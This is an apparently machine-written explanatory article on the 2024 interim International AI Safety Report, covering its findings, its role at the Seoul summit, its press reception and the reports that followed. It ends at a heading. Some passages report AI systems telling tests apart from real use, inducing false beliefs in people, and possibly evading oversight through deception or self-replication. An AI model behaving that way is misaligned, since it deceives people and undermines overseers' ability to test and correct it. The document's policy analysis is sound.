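# The Interim International AI Safety Report of May 2024: Its Launch and Reception at the Seoul Summit

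## What was the interim report, and how was it launched?

The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI surveys research on what the most capable AI systems can do, what harm could come from them, and which technical methods might reduce that harm. The UK government published the interim report on 17 May 2024, four days before the AI Seoul Summit, a meeting on AI safety co-hosted by Britain and South Korea. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chaired the work, and 75 experts contributed to it. The first full report followed in January 2025.

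### The commission

The idea for the report came from the AI Safety Summit that the UK held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Governments there discussed frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. On 2 November the summit's chair announced, in the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), that the 29 countries represented and the European Union had agreed to support a report on such models. The UK had commissioned Bengio to lead it and would supply the secretariat. Bengio was to summarise the best existing research without producing new material, make no policy or regulatory recommendations, and publish before the next summit, which gave him about six months.

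The UK government dropped the "State of the Science" title on 1 February 2024, when it named an advisory panel. Its press release that day, *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*, traced the guiding principles to practice at bodies such as the IPCC, which assesses climate research for the world's governments. Bengio (2024) also named the IPCC as the inspiration in a post on his website, *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*. The report resembles the IPCC's work mainly in its panel of government nominees and its lack of policy recommendations. Governments approve the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line, whereas Bengio did not need any government's approval for his summary.

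The name of the subject also changed, from frontier AI to general-purpose AI. The interim report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), defined general-purpose AI as AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks. The change made little practical difference, because the report concentrated on systems at least as capable as GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra, the leading models of that spring. It excluded narrow AI, which does one task or a few similar ones, mostly for lack of time, and it also excluded autonomous weapons. It cautioned against confusing general-purpose AI with artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses people on almost every cognitive task.

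### Who did what

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a short list of principles and procedures, gave the chair the final decision on the scope, choice of writers and wording of the interim report.

A writing group of 16 drafted the text under Bengio. Daniel Privitera of the KIRA Center was lead writer, and Sören Mindermann of Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montréal, coordinated the science. Most of the others came from universities, and a few came from research and civil society organisations such as Epoch AI and Mozilla. Twenty-six senior advisers guided the writers. They included Stuart Russell of Berkeley, Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University and Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas of the International Monetary Fund.

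The Expert Advisory Panel had 32 members, one nominated by each of 30 countries, the EU and the UN. Some were officials, such as Saif Khan of the US Department of Commerce, and others were academics, such as Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. They advised on the scope early on and later commented on a full draft. When they could not agree, Bengio decided, and a member who still objected could have the objection printed, as Ireland's member did.

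The secretariat was based in the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), a government body for research on advanced AI. Its staff helped recruit the writers, collated the panel's comments, coordinated the edits that followed, and advised Bengio on making the text suitable for policymakers.

Bengio wrote in the foreword that the UK government had agreed to the scientists' "complete independence", and the executive summary says the writers "collectively had full discretion" over the content. The government nevertheless provided the staff and owned the copyright. The report's independence therefore rests on Bengio's final say over the text, which the rules gave him. A disclaimer says that the report does not represent the views of the chair, any individual contributor, or any government that supported it, so a country did not endorse any of the findings by sending a nominee to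 the panel.

### The main findings

The interim report sorted the risks into three classes. Malicious use covers people who set out to do harm with AI, through fraud, fake sexual images, disinformation, cyber attacks or biological weapons. Malfunctions are harms that no user intends, and include products that fail to do what their users expect, biased decisions, and loss of control. Systemic risks come from the spread of AI through society, and include lost jobs, the concentration of AI development in a few countries and companies, energy use, and damage to privacy and copyright. The evidence for these risks is very uneven. The report treated scams, deepfakes and biased outputs as harm already under way, but found no consensus on how likely mass unemployment, AI-enabled terrorism and loss of control were, or when they might come.

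Much of that disagreement came from another, over the pace of progress. Each year, developers of leading models had been using about 4 times as much computing power for training and 2.5 times as much data as the year before, while algorithms became 1.5 to 3 times as efficient. If the trends held, some models at the end of 2026 would use 40 to 100 times the computing power of the largest published in 2023. Researchers disagreed about what this growth would achieve. Some thought that more scale, perhaps with moderate new ideas, could produce systems at a broadly human level or beyond on most cognitive tasks. Others thought that deep learning, the technique behind all these systems, lacked causal reasoning and common sense, that scale alone could not supply them, and that the necessary breakthroughs might take many years.

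Experts therefore differed on whether progress would be slow, rapid or extremely rapid, and the interim report did not take a side. It noted that the two views might be compatible, since current systems reasoned less well than most people but improved from one generation to the next. Shortages of data, chips, money or local electricity could also slow progress. Less than two years later, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the second full edition, recorded that leading systems had performed at gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad questions.

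The interim report concluded that no known method provides strong assurances or guarantees against harm from general-purpose AI. This is partly because developers train a model on data instead of programming it, and they cannot interpret most of what goes on inside it, so they test it by feeding it inputs and examining the outputs. These spot checks are useful, but they miss hazards because the system may behave differently with other users or in other circumstances. Developers can also train a model to withstand hostile inputs, but an adversary can typically find new ones with low to moderate effort. Outside auditors often lacked the access they needed for a rigorous assessment. Even if a given system were quite safe, its developer would have no way to demonstrate it.

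The interim report assessed technical methods but, as its commission required, offered no view on which policies would be appropriate. It also did not discuss how regulation might alter the pace of development. It came closest to advice in one sentence of the conclusion, where the writers appealed to the precautionary principle. Because the effects of AI would probably be profound and progress might stay rapid, they saw "an urgent need to broker consensus" and to fund work on the risks.

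### Cyber attacks, biological weapons and loss of control

The exact wording on these three risks matters because the interim report gives different answers for the systems of 2024 and for future systems.

The interim report found that AI could already lower the skill and cost needed for cyber attacks, and could automate some operations, such as tricking people into handing over access. Researchers had shown models hacking a highly insecure website on their own, but the same models failed at multi-step tasks that require longer planning. The report therefore concluded that there was "no substantial evidence yet" that general-purpose AI could automate sophisticated tasks in a way that would tip the balance towards attackers. It warned that better planning could let a future system find and exploit vulnerabilities at scale without human guidance, although defenders would gain from better AI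 too.

The "yet" no longer applies. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), dated 1 December 2026 and written by the AI Security Institute, which once hosted the report's secretariat, describes two OpenAI models that broke into a well-defended simulated network without human help. The models succeeded in every completed run, with their cyber safeguards switched off, and the testers had planted no deliberate way in. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre stated its own conclusion in the title *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

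The interim report assessed the risk from biological weapons by "uplift", meaning how much more a malicious person could do with AI than with the internet alone. It concluded that general-purpose AI systems for biological uses "do not present a clear current threat". The few studies available gave mixed results, and much of the relevant information was already public. An attacker would also need laboratory skill to make, weaponise and deliver the agent, and nobody had yet tested whether AI helps with that practical work. The conclusion is less reassuring than it may seem because it rests largely on a lack of studies, and the report added that future threats were hard to assess or rule out. It mentioned systems that could watch laboratory work through images and video and correct mistakes as they happened. For chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, it found too little research to assess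 the risk at all. The assessment of biological risk had changed by 2025, when Bengio and colleagues reported that several developers had added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

Loss of control means a possible future in which society can no longer meaningfully constrain AI systems, even when they are causing harm. The interim report described broad agreement that the systems of 2024 posed "no significant loss of control risk, due to their limited capabilities". Experts disagreed about future systems. Some called loss of control scenarios implausible, some thought them likely, and some considered them improbable but severe enough to deserve attention.

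According to the interim report, the likelihood of a loss of control could not be settled quickly, since there was no accepted method for estimating it. The report cited mathematical models in which idealised agents that plan well enough tend to resist interference and gather resources, because both help with almost any goal. But most of those models assume that the agent's goal is random, whereas real developers have considerable influence over what their systems pursue. A loss of control would not have to be catastrophic either, since computer viruses have long spread almost irreversibly and the internet still works. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues still judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to pose this risk, but saw them improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. Distinguishing tests from real use had also become more common among models, so tests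 before release could miss a dangerous ability.

### The launch on 17 May

The UK government released the report on a Friday, with the executive summary also in Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish. In the press release, *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight in first ever independent* (2024), Michelle Donelan, the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, said the work of Bengio's team would play "a substantial role informing our discussions" in Seoul the following week. Her claim can be checked against the texts that leaders and ministers agreed at the summit. Bengio said more mildly that the work would "help inform" policymakers' discussions at Seoul and beyond. Officials expected the final version by the end of the year, in time for the next summit in France. The press release also included much praise, all from people who had worked on the report.

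Some of the UK government's claims about the report went further than the record supports. It introduced the report as "new research supported by over 30 nations", but the commission had ruled out new material, and the nominees came from exactly 30 countries, the EU and the UN. On its publication page, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, the government called the report "a landmark moment of international collaboration" and wrote that the Expert Advisory Panel had overseen the work. Under the government's own rules, Bengio had that role and the panel only advised. The error about oversight is the more serious one, because it places the nominating governments closer to the findings than they were. The press release was fairer on substance, stating plainly that experts disagreed about current capabilities and the likelihood of extreme risks.

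Three forewords open the report. Bengio called it the beginning of a journey, admitted that it had surely missed some evidence and perspectives, and asked for feedback. Donelan wrote of the "Bletchley Effect", meaning what happens when brilliant minds gather to work on a great problem, and hoped the report would prompt research to close the gaps in knowledge. Lee Jong-Ho, South Korea's minister of science and ICT, was the only one of the three to mention that autonomous systems might exceed human control. Lee also asked for ways to reduce risk that suit both developing and developed countries.

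The report competed for attention that day with the news that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, no longer had a separate "superalignment" team, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). OpenAI had set up the team the year before to make sure that very advanced future AI would not turn on humankind. Both of its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left that week, and Leike wrote on the Friday that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI said that it had begun moving the work into its other research teams some weeks earlier. Its president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike the next morning that the company was willing to delay releases over safety concerns. The change was very unlikely to be a response to the interim report, which the Axios article does not mention. But the two stories reached readers together, and *Bengio's landmark report clocks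 pace of AI advances, potential risks* (Hemmadi, 2024), in the Canadian business publication The Logic, went through Bengio's findings and then ended with the news from OpenAI.

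## What part did the report play at the Seoul summit?

The AI Seoul Summit took place on 21 and 22 May 2024, partly online and partly in Seoul. The hosts had widened the agenda since the Bletchley summit to cover innovation and "inclusivity" as well as safety. The UK government's *About the AI Seoul Summit 2024* explained inclusivity as the equitable sharing of AI's opportunities and benefits.

President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea and British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak chaired a video call of leaders on the first evening. It was scheduled to last 90 minutes, according to Asia Business Daily's *One Day Before the 'AI Seoul Summit'*. The official programme, the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), lists the call's main business as a few participants explaining how they were keeping the promises they had made at Bletchley.

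Lee Jong-Ho and Michelle Donelan chaired an in-person meeting of ministers the next day. One session was on strengthening AI safety, and another, on sustainability and resilience, covered energy use, jobs, misinformation and bias. South Korea held a separate AI Global Forum at the same place that day, with mostly the same participants, according to *The AI Seoul Summit*, an analysis by Gregory Allen and Georgia Adamson of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

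### Where the report came up

According to the programme, participants in the ministers' session on safety were to "draw on" the interim report to discuss the risks from current and near-future models, ways to reduce those risks, and the next steps towards the final version. The UK government last updated the programme's web page three weeks after the summit but left it in the future tense, so it does not confirm that the discussion happened as planned.

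The accounts from people involved are short. Bengio wrote that the report "was delivered" at the summit on 22 May, which fits the programme. It had already been public for five days, so he presumably meant that somebody presented it to the ministers, but he did not describe the session. Donelan praised the report and the safety promises companies had made the day before in her speech that day, according to a summary in Dods Political Intelligence's *AI Seoul Summit Rundown*. Most of the summary concerns safety institutes and model testing.

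The warmest account came from Ima Bello, who represented the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group on AI risk, at the summit. She told Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit review* that the participating governments had unanimously welcomed the report, and that it could serve as a basis for informed policy-making. The ministers used a less enthusiastic verb in their own written statement. The Guardian's *Seoul summit showcases UK's progress on trying to make advanced AI safe* (2024) covers the second day but focuses on the safety institutes, and mentions the report only in a comment from the director of a British research institute.

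*AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the UK government's list of participants, shows that several organisations whose staff had worked on the report sent people to Seoul, including Bengio's institute Mila, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Concordia AI and Humane Intelligence. The list does not name individuals, so it does not show whether any of the report's writers spoke.

The report also helped to define who took part in the ministers' session. The programme described the session as including the report's participants, which were 30 countries, the EU and the UN, and every country that signed the ministers' text had a nominee on the report's Expert Advisory Panel. But this overlap is weak evidence that the findings had influence, because, according to Allen and Adamson, the hosts used the same invitation list as at Bletchley, where governments had commissioned the report.

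### What the leaders and ministers signed

The summit produced three texts, which the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reprints in full. All are political statements without legal force, so the choice of verb matters a lot.

On 21 May, the leaders of Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK, the US and the EU agreed the Seoul Declaration. None of its nine paragraphs mentions the interim report, although the declaration does mention a code of conduct from the G7's Hiroshima process, the OECD's AI principles and a resolution of the UN General Assembly. The leaders also said that they looked forward to a different expert report, due from the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI.

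The same leaders did mention Bengio's project in the annex, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which the Declaration "welcomes". In paragraph 2.2 they stated that they intended to build a shared scientific understanding with the help of assessments "such as the International AI Safety Report", and to let it "guide and align" their policies. This is the strongest sentence about the report in any of the three texts, because it connects the science to what governments do. It is also heavily qualified. The leaders stated an intention without promising a result, "such as" makes the report one example among possible others, and each government may decide when it is "appropriate" to use such assessments, in line with its own governance framework. The paragraph refers to the project in general and does not mention the interim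 version or its findings.

The Statement of Intent was mainly meant to start a network of national AI safety institutes. The UK government's announcement, *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), describes the network but does not mention the report.

On 22 May, ministers named the interim version in the Seoul Ministerial Statement, which 27 countries and the EU signed. In paragraph W2 they "note" its publication and its work to build a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI. In diplomatic language, to "note" something is to acknowledge it without approving its contents. Elsewhere in the statement, the ministers "commend" the two hosts and "welcome" efforts to retrain workers. Their choice of "note" was not necessarily a slight, since leaders had also only "noted" the companies' safety promises, which the British government was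 calling historic. The ministers also called the report independent, but they did not endorse any of its findings.

The ministers' statement used its firmest wording for future work. The ministers "resolve to work together to advance" later evidence-based reports on AI risk, although they did not mention money, staff or a permanent home for the work. They also looked forward to the final version before the next summit, in France. It was published in January 2025 as the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), whose panel also included an OECD nominee. In Seoul, the project therefore gained mostly political support for continuing. The smaller group made the pledge about policy, while the larger group only acknowledged the report and expressed support for its successor.

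### Weapons and human oversight

The best argument that the report had a deeper influence relies on two other paragraphs of the Ministerial Statement, where the ministers described capabilities that could pose "severe risks".

Paragraph 1.3 of the ministers' statement concerns a model that could "meaningfully assist" non-state actors in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. This is close to the interim report's idea of uplift. The report had found no clear current threat from biological uses and too little research to assess chemical ones, but the ministers treated the two kinds of weapon alike. The positions are compatible because the ministers described what a model could do without appropriate safeguards and did not claim that any existing model could do it. However, their statement does not show how thin the evidence was.

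Paragraph 1.4 concerns models that could evade human oversight by getting round safeguards, by manipulation and deception, or through "autonomous replication and adaptation" without human permission. The resemblance to the interim report is closer here. Bengio had listed the capabilities needed "to autonomously replicate and adapt" among those that could raise the risk of loss of control, and had described cases in which AI systems learned to induce false beliefs in people because it helped them reach a goal. The ministers also wanted more empirical data on highly capable AI agents, and the interim report had described research on the same subject as limited. However, the ministers did not use the phrase "loss of control" or mention that experts disagreed about whether it was plausible.

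The overlap does not prove that the ministers took anything from the report. They may have, since some of the panel members who had seen the draft were government officials. But the report summarised earlier research, including on replication, and the diplomats could have drawn on that research directly. The ministers reached their agreement only five days after the report was published. In paragraph 1.3 they cited the conventions on chemical and biological weapons and a Security Council resolution, but not the report.

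The ministers planned to identify thresholds at which the risk from a model would be severe without mitigation, and hoped to have proposals ready for the French summit. This plan, their main proposal, could not have come from the report's recommendations, because the report made none on policy. The similar wording more likely came from a common source, though the published texts are not enough to confirm this.

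### The companies' commitments

Sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on the first day, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the French summit. The framework would set thresholds for intolerable risk, and in the extreme case the company would not develop or deploy a model whose risk it could not keep below them.

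The companies did not cite the interim report. The closest reference in AGORA's copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), is a promise to take account of "science on AI risk identification, assessment, and mitigation", which would cover the report but also much other research. The UK government's announcement of the agreement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), named its forerunners as the Bletchley agreements, companies' voluntary commitments in the US, and the Hiroshima code of conduct. It mentioned the report only in Bengio's job description. Bengio welcomed the commitments in the announcement but added that they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures", a kind of personal opinion he had to keep out of the report.

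### China

Yi Zeng was China's nominee on the report's panel, and two of the senior advisers worked at Tsinghua University in Beijing. According to The Korea Times' *AI Seoul Summit to explore ideas on safety, innovation, inclusivity* (2024), the hosts did not invite China to the leaders' call, but a high-ranking Chinese official was due at the ministers' session. The UK government lists China as a participant. Its closing press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024), says that Chinese officials, academics and companies attended in person and that China "engaged in" the day's discussions on safety.

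China did not sign the Ministerial Statement. It is missing from the signatories in both the British press release and the Australian copy of the text. But the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *South Korea's Tech Prowess Takes Centre Stage at AI Seoul Summit* reported that Chinese representatives and companies had signed "ministerial and business statements" in Seoul. The official lists are better evidence, and the foundation may have confused the government with the companies, since the Chinese company Zhipu.ai did sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Chris Bryant, a Labour spokesman, asked in the House of Commons on 23 May whether China had signed, but the minister's reply did not address the question.

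China's missing signature on the Ministerial Statement does not mean that it rejected the report. The statement covered much more, including the plan for risk thresholds, and the British press release gave no reason for China's absence. Of the 30 countries with panel members, Brazil and Ireland did not sign individually either, although the EU's signature arguably covered Ireland. Yi Zeng was still China's nominee when the *International AI Safety Report* came out the following January, so China had stayed with the project.

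### What the British government told Parliament

Before the summit, Donelan predicted "a substantial role" for the report in the discussions. At the close, the UK government wrote that the report would "continue to underpin this shared approach to AI safety science". The ministers used weaker language in what they signed, noting the interim report and looking forward to the final one.

Saqib Bhatti, a junior technology minister, was more careful when he reported to MPs on 23 May (Hansard, House of Commons, *AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). He said the report aimed to give policymakers "a single source of information" and called its completion in six months an extraordinary achievement, given that the IPCC takes five to seven years over its reports. He also told MPs that countries had pledged to support future reports, which is a fair reading of W2.

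Bhatti's outline of the findings mentioned disinformation, fraud, scams, disruption to jobs, economic inequality, the limits of testing and the disagreement among experts, but left out biological weapons, cyber attacks and loss of control. A few minutes earlier, he had told MPs about the plan for thresholds and had given weapons and the evasion of human oversight as his examples. He did not connect the plan to the report, although this was an obvious moment to do so if the government believed that the report had shaped those paragraphs.

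The opposition did not use the findings either. Bryant quoted Bengio's remark about regulatory measures, which came from the press release on the companies' commitments, and asked why the government had not legislated. Bhatti answered that it would do so "when the time is right". By then Dods thought the announcement of a general election had overshadowed the whole summit.

Outside government, most attention went to the safety institutes. The people who spoke to Computer Weekly generally agreed that the summit's biggest achievement was the commitment to create more of them and have them work together, which Bello called "a very practical outcome". Allen and Adamson agreed, identifying at least two substantive results, the growing number of institutes and the agreement to link them in a network. They also saw some merit in the complaint that the wider agenda had diluted the focus on safety.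 They mentioned the interim report, but as a product of the Bletchley summit.

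## How did the press and experts judge it?

### The news coverage

Most journalists who covered the interim report led with uncertainty. The Canadian Press, a news agency, opened its story by reporting that the experts could not agree on the risk from AI. Global News ran that story as *Will AI help or harm us?*, and the website of the Saskatchewan radio station CJME also ran it, crediting Anja Karadeglija (2024). Computer Weekly's *Report highlights disagreement among experts on AI safety* made the same point in its headline and first sentence.

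In Britain, The Independent carried the PA news agency's story, *AI experts 'uncertain' on technology's future, report says* (Landi, 2024). The headline mentioned uncertainty, but the story opened with what AI could do for wellbeing, prosperity and research, and with the fraud, disinformation and inequality it could bring. Landi was the only one of these reporters to point out that AI companies had not had much input so far. But the story credited the report to the governments' nominees, who had only advised on it.

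The Logic led with the pace of progress. Hemmadi called the report "the world's highest-stakes literature review" and summarized its finding as AI moving very fast in an unclear direction. He listed concerns including scams, discrimination and lost jobs, and called them "well-worn". That is fair, but it is hardly a fault in a report that was not supposed to contain new research.

The emphasis on disagreement came partly from the British government. Its press release had highlighted "a lack of universal agreement among AI experts", and the first sentence of Computer Weekly's article repeats much of that wording. Bengio's conclusion also begins with how uncertain the future of AI is, so the reporters did not distort the report. But readers who stopped after the first few lines would have missed what the experts did agree on. Further down, Hemmadi reported their agreement that testing a model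 cannot guarantee its safety, and Karadeglija reported their agreement that the systems of 2024 did not threaten human control. The impression of disagreement seems to have lasted. When the first full report came out in January 2025, Computer Weekly recalled the interim version as evidence that experts did not agree on the biggest risks.

None of the four stories quoted an independent expert on the report's quality. Computer Weekly came closest with a comment from Marietje Schaake, whom it introduced as a policy director at Stanford University. The article did not mention that Schaake was also one of the report's senior advisers, and the comment came from the government's press release.

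The report seems to have drawn modest attention, with some news agency stories on the day and articles in the business and technology press. Coverage in languages other than English is hard to find, even in Korean and French, though South Korea was about to co-host the summit and Bengio works in Montréal. The UK government translated the executive summary, but not into Korean. Later editions received more support in Seoul. KDI's *'2026 International AI Safety Report' Presentation and Discussion Event Held* describes a meeting of experts that the British embassy hosted there in May 2026.

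### Praise from contributors and from outsiders

The UK government's press release of 17 May, *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight*, quoted praise for the report from 13 of its contributors. Seven were senior advisers, five sat on the Expert Advisory Panel, and one, Yejin Choi, belonged to the writing group. The press release gave their outside jobs but not these roles, so readers could learn of the connection only from the report's list of contributors or from the few who mentioned it themselves.

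Most of the experts praised the report's breadth and balance. Nuria Oliver, Spain's nominee, called it the "most comprehensive and balanced view to date" of the risks from general-purpose AI. Ziv Katzir, Israel's nominee, thought it was perhaps the most methodical and nuanced attempt so far to map what will shape the technology's future. Andrew Yao, a senior adviser, called it "timely and authoritative". Yi Zeng, China's nominee, was glad that the writers had adopted his main suggestions, but he described the report as a good starting point and said it would not be enough to prevent all the risks.

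These comments are weak evidence of the report's quality, since the speakers were judging their own work and the government chose which of them to quote. They are better evidence of its fairness, because the contributors disagreed about a great deal and each was well placed to notice if the text had misrepresented their side. Even so, praising the report may have been part of the panel members' role. According to the 2025 version of the official member list for the *International AI Safety Report*, members will "share and promote the findings" in their own countries.

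Chinasa Okolo, a member of the writing group, published *Examining the capabilities and risks of advanced AI systems* (Okolo, 2024) that September at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Okolo, who had contributed the report's analysis of how AI systems underrepresent non-Western languages and cultures, disclosed the connection in the first line and mostly summarised the findings. Okolo ended by calling for governments, researchers and campaigners from the Global South to have a bigger role than they had in producing the report.

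Fewer outside readers commented, and they were on the whole less effusive. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin summarised the report at length and with care, in the first of three planned articles, and concluded that "a clearer picture of the challenges - and the unknowns" emerged from it. The firm added the views of Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, as an example of scepticism about current methods. It also quoted Bronwyn Fox, chief scientist of Australia's national science agency, who had called the report "brave and insightful", but did not mention that she was Australia's nominee on the panel. In Britain, the trade association techUK found the analysis nuanced in *DSIT releases the interim International Scientific Report*, even though Bengio had kept its industry out of the drafting.

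The strongest praise from people mostly outside the project came in August 2024, from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the Oxford Martin School's AI Governance Initiative. In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) called the report the most significant step so far towards a global understanding of the risks from advanced AI. They were not wholly independent of the report, since Kwan Yee Ng, one of the paper's 24 authors, had been in the report's writing group, and Claire Dennis later joined its secretariat. But they also gave the most detailed criticism of the report, which makes their praise easier to trust.

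### Complaints about scope and process

Pouget and colleagues identified four limitations:

- The report covered only general-purpose AI, and so left out facial recognition and recommendation algorithms, which were already affecting many people.
- It was about risks, although many governments and companies care at least as much about benefits. Ireland's nominee, Ciarán Seoighe, had objected to the tone for a related reason.
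- Only a few dozen countries took part, most of them rich, under procedures that the UK had written alone.
- It relied on published sources, with no way to use companies' confidential data or to hear from the public.

They considered such compromises inevitable in so new and urgent a project.

Bengio had already conceded several of these points and raised others in a chair's note at the end of the interim report. He wrote that the short time had left many important issues "unaddressed or only covered briefly". He wanted the next edition to cover more of the literature and be clearer about how convincing particular studies were. He defended the decision to cover only general-purpose AI.

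Bengio said he had excluded company representatives to avoid conflicts of interest. This was a reasonable precaution in a report about the dangers of their products, but it also limited input from the companies, which knew the most about the newest systems. The exclusion was incomplete, since the report cited company research, marked with an asterisk in the references, and Japan's nominee on the panel, Hiroaki Kitano, worked for Sony.

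Civil society had barely more say. Bengio acknowledged consulting a "very limited set" of organisations. The secretariat thanked five bodies for their comments, all based in the UK, including the AI Safety Institute, which hosted the secretariat. This was a weakness in a report meant to be international, and probably a result of haste, since a London secretariat with only six months to work would naturally turn to people nearby.

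Bengio invited companies and civil society groups to email evidence for the full report. He also said that the global "AI divide" (unequal access to the technology's benefits) and the effects of AI on the environment needed more space than the page or so each had received in the interim report.

### What the full report changed

The clearest improvement was in who could comment on the draft. The first full *International AI Safety Report* lists 19 civil society reviewers, including groups from Australia, Israel, New Zealand and Turkey, and 14 from industry, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai. OpenAI is not on the list. According to the UK government, the chair and writers considered all the feedback, but neither industry nor governments influenced the content. The review did more to address the complaint about consultation than the one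 about confidential information, because companies can comment on a draft without sharing unpublished data.

In the May press release, Fox hoped that future reports would include the voices of First Nations peoples. This request seems to have been heard, as the Australian government's *International AI safety report 2025* (2025) names Old Ways New, an Indigenous-led consultancy, among the Australian contributors to the full report.

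Coverage of the environment grew from about a page to eleven pages. The new section estimated that data centres and data transmission produced about 1% of the world's energy-related greenhouse gas emissions, and that AI used 10–28% of data centres' energy capacity. It also covered water use and the "rebound effect", in which greater efficiency saves less than expected because people use more. The section still could not give precise totals because companies published too little about their energy use.

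The section on the AI divide grew less, to about four pages, and narrowed to the divide in research and development, although Bengio had asked for more on what prevents people from benefiting equally from AI. It discussed the rising cost of training models, the concentration of skilled researchers in a few countries, and "ghost work", the mostly hidden and often insecure labour of preparing training data, much of which companies outsource to poorer countries. It found little evidence on which remedies work. Okolo's call for wider participation was only partly met, since the panel still drew on the same 30 countries.

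The interim report had been rushed. For its successor, the team had more time and 29 writers instead of 16, so it also added a discussion of models that anyone can download and pointed out gaps in the evidence on each risk. But the writers finished on 5 December 2024, and later that month OpenAI announced test results for a model called o3 that were well above any earlier system's, so the report was already out of date when it was published. Bengio had to add a note at the front, admitting that one of the results was a breakthrough he had thought out of reach until recently. In October 2025, his team began publishing shorter updates between editions because a yearly report could not keep up, as AAP's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* announced.

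Britain's role changed the least. Its original procedures called for an "open and publicly known" process, with an exception for government confidentiality and security. Pouget and colleagues objected to the UK's power to set such rules alone, but thought the expertise of its AI Safety Institute had helped greatly. In January 2025 the UK government promised to keep providing the secretariat until countries agreed on a long-term international home, and it was still doing so that October.

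### Who should produce such reports?

The obvious alternative to a national host was a body like the IPCC, and to Gilbert + Tobin the interim report seemed to be an attempt to copy the IPCC. According to Pouget and colleagues, the approval of 195 governments helps the IPCC's findings reach national policy. But it also slows the process, and critics have accused the IPCC of softening its predictions to reach political compromise. No government could hold up the interim report, which allowed Bengio's team to produce it in six months but also meant that no government was committed to its findings.

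The IPCC's method is also harder to apply to AI, because it relies on peer-reviewed research, whereas important work on AI often appears without peer review and companies own much of the best data. The UN's committee on atomic radiation is a closer parallel to Bengio's arrangement, in that governments review the scientists' drafts but do not approve them. Pouget and colleagues described the committee but did not make this comparison. They doubted that its approach would work for AI, because radiation science is fairly stable and the committee avoids questions of economic benefit.

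They concluded that no single institution could be fast, rigorous and politically legitimate at once, so they recommended two reports. The UN would produce a broad one every few years, covering benefits as well as risks, with governments closely involved in the writing, as they are at the IPCC. Independent scientists would produce the other at least once a year, covering only the risks of advanced AI, under a permanent host outside the UN. The two bodies could share experts and attend each other's meetings, but neither should have to wait for the other.

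Pouget and colleagues found no ideal host for the scientists' report. The new network of AI safety institutes had the relevant knowledge but included only a few friendly, mostly wealthy governments, and not China. The OECD had long produced technical reports every year but was seen as a club of rich nations. The International Science Council, a non-governmental body that links scientific organisations, was the most independent but often raised its money project by project. Pouget and colleagues therefore wanted the British-led process to continue until something else was ready. If only one report were possible, they thought a scientific report led by the UN would be the most viable.

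In 2025, the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, though it is not the kind of panel they recommended. Its 40 members, from 37 countries, took up their posts in February 2026. They serve in a personal capacity, according to Mila, Bengio's institute. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. They presented a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, a few days before governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

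The panel works much as Bengio's team did in 2024. Scientists write the text, governments discuss it afterwards, and nobody makes policy recommendations. Pouget and colleagues had warned against a purely scientist-led process at the UN, because it might lose the legitimacy that comes from involving governments and still give too little attention to the risks of advanced AI. At the launch, according to the United Nations transcript, an Al Jazeera reporter asked why the panel did not recommend an international body to examine new models before release. Bengio answered that recommendations would make the panel's work "very politicized" and damage its ability to provide evidence.

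The new panel addresses some of the complaints about the interim report. Its mandate comes from the General Assembly instead of one host government, and it covers opportunities as well as risks. But its members were also short of time. Ressa said that they had written the report in about a month and a half, and that its figures, which ran to May, already felt old. The members left out military uses of AI, as Bengio had left out autonomous weapons in 2024, and judged the evidence on the environment too uneven for firm conclusions.

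For now there are two reports, as Pouget and colleagues wanted, but scientists wrote both. Bengio led the February 2026 edition of the older one as well as co-chairing the UN panel. His dual role makes the reports easier to coordinate but less independent of each other, and Pouget and colleagues had warned against relying too much on a single source. The UN panel's next annual report is due in time for the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

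## Did it say too much or too little about catastrophic risk?

### The case for saying more

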